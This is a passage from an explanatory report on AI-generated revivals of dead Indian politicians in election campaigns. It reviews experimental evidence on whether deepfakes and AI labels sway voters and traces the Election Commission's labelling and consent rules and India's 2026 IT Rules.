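Devika Malik expected a wider effect. She told Al Jazeera that sentimental appeals from particular leaders or families could sway opinion, especially when a party personalises them and sends them by WhatsApp. Raman's objection applies less to these messages, because they can reach people who would never attend a DMK rally. But Malik was describing a more targeted use than the Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa clips, which were the same for everyone. Diggaj Mogra, the consultant, doubted that even personalised messages would work for long. He compared them to party WhatsApp groups, which people stopped reading once they belonged to hundreds.

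All of these are forecasts by informed people, and Shastri himself added that "we will have to wait and see".

### Does knowing that a clip is fake cancel its effect?

Several experiments suggest that deepfakes that make their speakers look bad can damage their reputations even when viewers realise the clips are fake. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran one of the largest, published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys over a week in 2021. They were randomly assigned to watch either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. The American deepfake showed the Democrat Nancy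 Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue.

Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real videos, yet their opinion of both politicians fell, most of all among people who had supported them. Fact-checks made viewers more sceptical of the footage but did not restore their opinion of the politicians. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the week.

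These videos attacked living politicians, so they cannot show that a flattering clip of a dead one wins support. More relevant to Tamil Nadu, they changed what people thought of the speaker but not what they thought of the cause the speaker seemed to endorse. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi did not think better of the riot. The AI Karunanidhi is of little use to the DMK unless people's affection for him carries over to Stalin, and this experiment gives no reason to think it would.

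*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) measured the effect of warning people that a video is a deepfake. In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched what looked like a secret recording of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting to a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

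| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, with a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, with a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Control video, with noise covering the confession | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the gap between the unlabelled deepfake and the control. Across the experiments, the video influenced even people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the task may explain part of this, because Carter was fictional and participants who had to judge him had little to go on except the video. A warning may also work differently on a confession, which is evidence about a fact, than on an endorsement, which appeals to loyalty.

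Labels made even less difference to written arguments. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points whether the label credited AI or a human expert, even though most readers believed the label. A label could weaken a revival more, because a revival depends on who seems to be speaking, while the quality of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

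The Utah experiment is weaker evidence of influence than its conclusions suggest. Amacher and colleagues asked participants how they would vote before and after watching a video. They found no significant difference in opinion change between those who saw real videos and those who saw deepfakes, and concluded that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as real media. But they measured change as an absolute value, so moving away from the speaker's position counted the same as moving towards it. They also describe no group that watched nothing, so it is unclear how much answers would have changed without a video. The result could mean that both kinds of video persuaded people equally well or that neither persuaded anyone.

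Parties may not lose support for using AI deceptively, even among voters who disapprove. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), researchers randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about deceptive campaign uses of AI, to read about other campaign uses, or to be in a control group. Those who read about deception disapproved of it, but their support for the party involved did not fall. If Indian voters react the same way, the risk of losing votes would give parties little reason to keep the labels on their clips.

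### Experiments with dead speakers

No published experiment or survey appears to have tested the effect of an endorsement by a dead politician, in India or elsewhere, although there are enough clips to study. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reported that in January 2024 a politician from Indonesia's Golkar party posted an AI video of Suharto, the late dictator, urging people to vote for Golkar candidates. The video's appeal for votes is more direct than any quoted from the AI Karunanidhi.

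In the closest study, *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie telling their life story or read the same words as text. Readers became more absorbed in the story, which in turn made them find it more credible and enjoyable and more willing to share it. *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, another version of the same paper, adds that a revival's impact seems to depend on how much the person means to the audience. Participants identified more with Einstein than with Curie. A Tamil voter who called Jayalalithaa "Mother" has a tie to her that few people have to either scientist, so the advantage of text might shrink or reverse. The Einstein and Curie clips also didn't ask viewers to do anything, such as vote for a party.

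*Let the Dead Talk* (2023), an earlier study by Haoran Chu and Hang Lu, tested AI revivals in messages meant to change behaviour around drunk driving and domestic violence. It found that realism, compassion and surprise shaped people's reactions, according to the University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Research Papers on Deepfake Narratives, Vaccine Communication*. The role of surprise is a reason to take Mogra's point about novelty seriously, because a party can't keep surprising people with the same dead leader.

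Research on deepfakes of living politicians does not settle whether video influences voters more than text. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, a first-year student used simple online tools to make deepfakes of Irish politicians. The deepfakes planted false memories in a test on 443 people, but they had no clear advantage over text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain-text misinformation*. In Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), which tested 2,085 people, fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician and changed voting intentions, while text alone did not do substantial damage. Videos faked with ordinary editing did as much damage as AI ones.

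### Why the election results cannot settle it

Before the 2024 Lok Sabha election, Tamil Nadu's two main parties each revived a dead leader. The DMK used clips of Karunanidhi, and the AIADMK used clips of Jayalalithaa. The DMK won 22 of the state's 39 seats and its allies won the other 17, leaving the AIADMK with none. It is hard to credit Karunanidhi's clips with the DMK's victory when Jayalalithaa's brought her party no similar success.

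The DMK's result can also be explained without the AI clips. Its alliance had already won 38 of the 39 seats in 2019, before the DMK or the AIADMK had made an AI revival, so it had only one seat left to gain. In 2024 the AIADMK and the BJP split the opposition vote by running against each other. The AIADMK's defeat doesn't prove that its clip failed, since the party might have done slightly worse without it.

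Candidates whom dead politicians endorsed by name fared no more consistently. Vijay Vasanth held Kanniyakumari after an AI version of his father appealed to voters, but V. Joy lost Attingal, in Kerala, despite the AI revival of E. K. Nayanar. Joy lost by only 684 votes, so even a small effect could have changed the result, but nobody knows whether the clip won or lost him votes. Before the 2026 Tamil Nadu state election, the DMK and Vijay's TVK both released AI videos of Annadurai. The DMK lost office and Vijay became chief minister.

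### A comparison that would isolate the effect

To find out what a revival adds to a message, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to groups. One group would watch the AI Karunanidhi make an appeal, a second would watch a living DMK leader make the same appeal, a third would read it as text under Karunanidhi's name, and a fourth would receive no appeal, as a baseline. An appeal for a little-known local candidate would suit this better than praise of Stalin, which would sound odd if Stalin were the living leader delivering it.

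If the AI Karunanidhi won more support than the living leader, the difference would measure how much the dead leader's standing adds. The living leader's video should also be AI-made, so that the comparison doesn't confuse the effect of a dead speaker with the effect of AI. The difference in support between the AI Karunanidhi and the text would show how much the face and voice add. Another text, in which the party says what Karunanidhi "would have wanted", would test the campaign makers' claim that a clip is only a new way of saying this.

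Researchers would also need to randomise the AI label, ask viewers whether they thought the speech was real, and repeat the questions a week later, because the damage to Pelosi and Buma faded quickly. They should record which way each person moved, and report results separately by party and age to test Shastri's predictions. In *Measuring the Effects of Deepfakes on Voting*, Peloquin-Skulski, Feizi and colleagues have planned a similar study of living politicians. It compares AI-made endorsements by American presidents as text, image and video, and they expect video to have the largest effect.

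The main obstacle is sample size. A revival that raised a candidate's support from 50% to 52% could decide a close seat. By the standard calculation, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. The Utah experiment had 632 participants in total.

A field trial could measure votes instead of stated intentions. India publishes results for individual polling stations, so a party could send the revival to WhatsApp users around some randomly chosen stations and the text to users around others, then compare the results. People would forward the clip between these areas, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

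## What the Election Commission required

Between May 2024 and October 2025, the Election Commission sent parties three advisories on AI content and one reminder, without waiting for evidence that AI clips change votes. Its instructions went from a short ban on deepfakes to a detailed labelling rule. Most of the documented revivals appeared before these instructions existed or outside the election periods they covered.

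### From a ban to a label

The digital-rights group SFLC.in held an expert discussion on 7 March 2024 about AI and the coming election, then wrote to the chief election commissioner. Its *Joint letter to ECI on generative AI and manipulated media content* (2024) called for urgent intervention, but the Commission issued no AI instructions until voting was well under way.

On 2 May the Delhi High Court heard a lawyers' organisation that wanted guidelines against deepfake videos. The judges told the organisation to put its request to the Commission, and asked the Commission to decide by 6 May, NDTV reported. They said they could not devise a policy in the middle of an election. They also declined to order the Commission to stop the videos, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court "trusts ECI to act" on deepfake videos*.

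In its press note of 6 May, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), the Election Commission of India told parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video. Parties had to remove any such content within three hours of being notified and warn the person in the party responsible. The note listed laws that already applied, including the Information Technology Act, the penal code and the election statutes, and created no new offence.

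Taken literally, this ban covers even a labelled AI revival of Karunanidhi. But the same note warns against deepfakes that "distort information or propagate misinformation". *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a set of training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, lists synthetic content alongside false information and posts that impersonate someone. The Commission was probably trying to prevent deception.

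Its advisory of 16 January 2025 supports that reading, since it would make little sense to label something already banned. The advisory required parties to label material that AI had generated or "significantly altered" as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content", according to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025). Campaign advertisements also needed disclaimers. National Herald illustrated *Transparency on AI use in poll campaigns* with an AI video from the Delhi assembly election campaign, which was already under way. In the video, made by the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution and died in 1956, blesses the party's leader, Arvind Kejriwal.

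On 9 October 2025, three days after announcing the Bihar election, the Commission repeated the labelling rule and addressed it to leaders, candidates and star campaigners as well as parties. In *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025), the Election Commission of India also reminded them that the Model Code of Conduct covers posts on the internet. Under the code, parties may criticise rivals only for their policies, record and work, and not for any part of their private lives unconnected with public activities.

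The advisory of 24 October 2025 went much further. Joy (2025), in *Contaminating level-playing field*, quotes or describes its main requirements:

- A label must cover at least 10% of the visible display, or the first 10% of an audio clip's duration. On video it belongs at the top of the screen.
- The caption or metadata must name the entity that generated the content.
- Parties must not publish or forward unlawful content that misrepresents a person without consent in a way likely to mislead voters.
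- Parties must take down misleading AI content on their official accounts within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report.
- Parties must keep internal records of all AI-generated campaign material, with creator details and timestamps, for the Commission to check on request.

The Commission said that hyper-realistic synthetic content was "contaminating the level-playing field" and could "masquerade as the truth". It also wanted to "preserve electoral integrity and voter trust", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *EC Advisory To Control Misuse Of AI Content During Elections*. One of its examples was content showing political leaders delivering "electorally sensitive messages". That description fits AI revivals of dead leaders, though the Commission may have been thinking of living ones.

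### Which clips the rules reached

The Model Code took effect for the 2024 Lok Sabha election on 16 March, when the Commission announced the dates. The best-known clips appeared in the following order relative to that date and the later advisories.

| Clip | Released | Model Code in force there? | Commission's AI instructions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karunanidhi, Salem and book launch | 21 and 23 January 2024 | No | None |
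| Jayalalithaa's voice | 24 February 2024 | No | None |
| Vasanthakumar, Kanniyakumari | April 2024 | Yes | None |
| Karunanidhi, DMK anniversary | 17 September 2024 | No | Deepfake ban |
| Heeraben Modi, Bihar | 10 September 2025 | No | Deepfake ban and labels |
| Annadurai, by the TVK | September 2025 | No | Deepfake ban and labels |

The Commission had no rules on AI in early 2024 for the DMK and AIADMK to break. Vasanthakumar's appeal for his son fell under the Model Code, but the code's limits on criticism did not restrict the clip, which attacked nobody. Tamil Nadu voted on 19 April and Kerala on 26 April, so the instructions of 6 May came too late for the campaign in either state.

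It is less clear whether the January 2025 labelling rule applied to the clips of September 2025. The advisory's title limits it to content that parties use "for Election Campaigning", and Bihar's parties were already campaigning before the Commission announced the election. Congress had labelled the Heeraben video anyway, and the Patna High Court stopped it. If Congress had posted it a month later, the BJP could also have invoked the Model Code's protection of private life. Congress could have answered that complaining about queues during demonetisation is criticising a policy.

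### What ten per cent means

On a standard high-definition frame, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, a full-width label covering ten per cent of the area has to be 108 pixels high. On a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920, it has to be 192 pixels high. Both labels are hard to overlook, unlike a small mark in a corner.

For audio, the required length of the label depends on the length of the clip. The Jayalalithaa clip ran for about a minute, so today it would need a label over its first six seconds. Her thanks to "this technology" would probably not qualify even if they came that early, because the phrase doesn't mention AI or resemble any of the Commission's suggested labels.

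The rule is awkward for longer recordings. If the DMK issued Karunanidhi's eight-minute book-launch speech as audio only, the label would have to cover the first 48 seconds. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) describes a lighter requirement, to announce the label during the first 10% of the clip, so a two-second announcement anywhere in those 48 seconds would be enough. The wording Joy quotes, that the label covers the "initial 10% duration", fits the stricter version better.

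The rule requires a visual label on video and a timed label on audio. The quoted text does not require a video to carry both, so a correctly labelled video may have only a visual label, which is lost when someone forwards just the sound.

### Whose consent counts

The consent clause comes closest to regulating whether a party may revive someone at all. In the wording Joy reports, content breaks the clause only if it is unlawful, gives a false impression of who "any person" is or how they look or sound, does so without "his consent", and is likely to deceive voters. The Commission has issued no known ruling on how the clause applies to the dead, so that depends on how one reads the wording.

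The phrase "any person" may not include the dead. Lawmakers tend to mention the dead explicitly when they want to protect them, as they did in India's criminal defamation law. Brazil's electoral court did so in 2024, when it banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy, whether they show living, dead or fictitious people. "His consent" also suggests someone who can give or refuse it. The argument for including the dead is that the clause exists to protect voters, and a party can mislead them about a dead leader's words as easily as about a living one's.

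If the dead do count, "his consent" most naturally means the consent of the person shown, and the clause mentions no heir or party who could give it instead. Permission given in life might be enough, but there is no record that Karunanidhi, Jayalalithaa or Annadurai gave any. On this reading, Stalin could not consent for his father. The DMK's use of Karunanidhi and the TVK's use of Annadurai both lack consent, and it makes no difference whether a party shows its own leader or a rival's.

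However, a party that uses a clip without consent breaks the clause only if the content is also "unlawful", meaning that it already breaks some other law. No Indian statute generally forbids imitating the dead. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) leaves the word "unlawful" out of its summary, which makes the clause look like a general ban on imitating people deceptively.

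A clearly labelled revival probably falls outside the consent clause for another reason too, since viewers who see a large strip reading "AI-Generated" are unlikely to mistake the voice for a real recording. The clause covers false identity, appearance and voice but not false opinions, so it does not address Amber Sinha's objection to ascribing opinions to the dead. An unlabelled revival already breaks the labelling rule, so the consent clause adds little to that rule.

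### Enforcing an advisory

Article 324 of the constitution gives the Commission the superintendence, direction and control of elections, and courts have let it use this power on matters the statutes don't cover. The Commission invoked the article in October 2025. Business Today reported that the advisory took effect at once and applies to all general elections and by-elections until further orders, so the Commission does not have to reissue the rules for each campaign.

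This gives the advisory more weight than a request, but the reported text sets no penalty for leaving off a label. To punish anyone, the authorities have to find a breach of another law, and few of those apply to an admiring revival. Under the Representation of the People Act, for example, a false statement about a candidate's personal character can be a corrupt practice, but having Karunanidhi praise Stalin's government is unlikely to count.

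The police cases on record concern living politicians. Days before the January 2025 advisory, Delhi Police registered a case against the AAP over AI videos of Modi and the home minister, Amit Shah, according to Joy. In March 2026, Kerala Police registered a case against X and an account holder over an AI video showing Modi and the Election Commission, alleging an "intention of causing riots in society". The Wire reported that police said they were acting on a complaint received through official channels, including the Commission. The case shows a risk in leaving AI content to criminal law, because the Commission was both a subject of the video and one of the bodies that flagged it.

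The three-hour rule has limits. The clock starts only when somebody notices or reports a clip, and in the October 2025 advisory the rule covers official party accounts. It doesn't help with a video shown at a rally, because the audience has gone home before anyone can complain, and it doesn't cover copies that supporters forward privately. A party also has to judge quickly whether a clip is synthetic, which is easy to get wrong. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, recalls that Modi warned about deepfakes in 2023 after seeing what he took for an AI video of himself dancing, but the video was real footage of a lookalike.

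Advertisements face a stricter check. The Election Commission of India's *Political Parties to get advertisements pre-certified by MCMC* (2025) describes an order requiring parties and candidates in the Bihar campaign to apply to a Media Certification and Monitoring Committee, an official screening body, for approval of their political advertisements. But the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, had explained in the 2024 slides that videos posted on a party's own social media accounts do not count as political advertisements. If that still held, a party needed approval to run a revival as a paid advertisement but could post the same clip on its own account without approval.

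Some critics wanted the Commission to look for deepfakes itself. One petitioner asked for a "Deepfake Monitoring Cell" that could approve AI advertisements in advance and order immediate takedowns, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2025). Such a unit could act without complaints, but it would give officials more power to block satire such as the dream video before anyone saw it.

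In Bihar, the Commission promised a "strict watch" on social media and strict action against violations. It is not known to have ordered the removal of any AI revival there or penalized anyone over one. This doesn't show that it ignored any, because no revival is documented in Bihar after the Model Code took effect.

### The IT Rules of February 2026

The central government then issued binding rules that required platforms, but not parties, to label such content. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover audio and video artificially created or altered so that it appears real or, as LiveLaw put it, "indistinguishable from natural persons or real-world events". Routine editing and accessibility improvements are exempt.

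This definition depends on how a clip appears, so a realistic revival fits it whether or not "person" in the Commission's consent clause includes the dead. An obviously cartoonish revival might not fit, but the Commission's labelling rule covers any AI-made campaign material.

Platforms must label such content visibly or, for audio, with a spoken notice at the start. Where technically feasible, they must also embed metadata that can trace the tool behind it. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and run technical checks on the answer, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*. They may not let anyone remove the labels, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of a party's own captions. The time for removing content at the authorities' request fell from 36 hours to three, DW reported. Hogan Lovells' *India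 introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that platforms must proactively detect unlawful synthetic content.

The Commission had modelled parts of its October 2025 advisory on a draft of these rules that the ministry had published two days earlier. The draft contained the 10% figure, but the final rules require only a prominent and easily noticeable label. India's only exact measurement is therefore in an advisory that states no penalty, and the legally binding rules are more open to interpretation.

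A label also doesn't settle whether a clip is lawful. In September 2026 an AI video of Kerala's chief minister, V. D. Satheesan, dancing with electricity workers during a power shortage drew more than 10 million views. The maker had labelled it and called it entertainment, but Open Magazine found "no automatic answer" on its legality. Satheesan is alive and could go to court over his likeness, but nobody could do that for Annadurai if such rights end at death, as the Madras and Delhi judges held.

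### Tamil Nadu in 2026

The Tamil Nadu election of 2026 was the state's first general election under both the October advisory and the amended IT Rules. The Commission announced it on 15 March, together with elections in Assam, Kerala, West Bengal and Puducherry. Archana Patnaik, Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer, repeated the 10% labelling and three-hour removal rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* (2026). The newspaper describes the consent clause as requiring disclosure of content that misrepresents someone without consent. The October advisory forbids such content, so this is more likely a reporting error than a softer rule for Tamil Nadu.

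The Election Commission now required advance approval for advertisements on public display screens, on social media and in bulk voice messages, according to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026). A party would have had to submit an advertisement in Jayalalithaa's cloned voice before sending it to thousands of phones.

By 19 April the authorities in the five elections had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts, through removals, police cases, clarifications and rebuttals. That total includes posts that threatened public order or made false claims about the voting process, and the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) gives no separate figure for AI content or for Tamil Nadu. The total therefore doesn't show how many unlabelled AI clips the authorities caught, or how many of those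 were revivals.

Fact-checkers found that parties and platforms did not apply the labelling rules consistently. The Quint (2026) counted at least 19 widely circulated AI videos linked to the elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu between January and April, many of which lacked adequate disclosure. Because the count comes from one newsroom, it is weak evidence of how common violations were.

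The closest thing to a complaint about a revival came on 3 April, when the Communist Party of India (Marxist) complained to Patnaik about an AI video in which a voice resembling the deity Murugan's urges a devotee to vote for the BJP's lotus symbol. DT Next's *CPM flags poll code violations, seeks action on AI video, IPS posting* (2026) reports that the party objected to the video as a religious appeal for votes, which election rules forbid with or without AI. The outcome is not on record.

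No decision applying the labelling rule or the consent clause to a dead politician has emerged from the Tamil Nadu election. The Federal's survey of AI in the campaign describes the Annadurai and Karunanidhi clips but mentions no action by the Commission. Both clips predate the October 2025 advisory. The AI conversation between MGR and Vijay, which Dinamani reported in October 2026, came months after the election. By then the campaign rules had lapsed in most or all of the state, though the IT Rules still applied to platforms.
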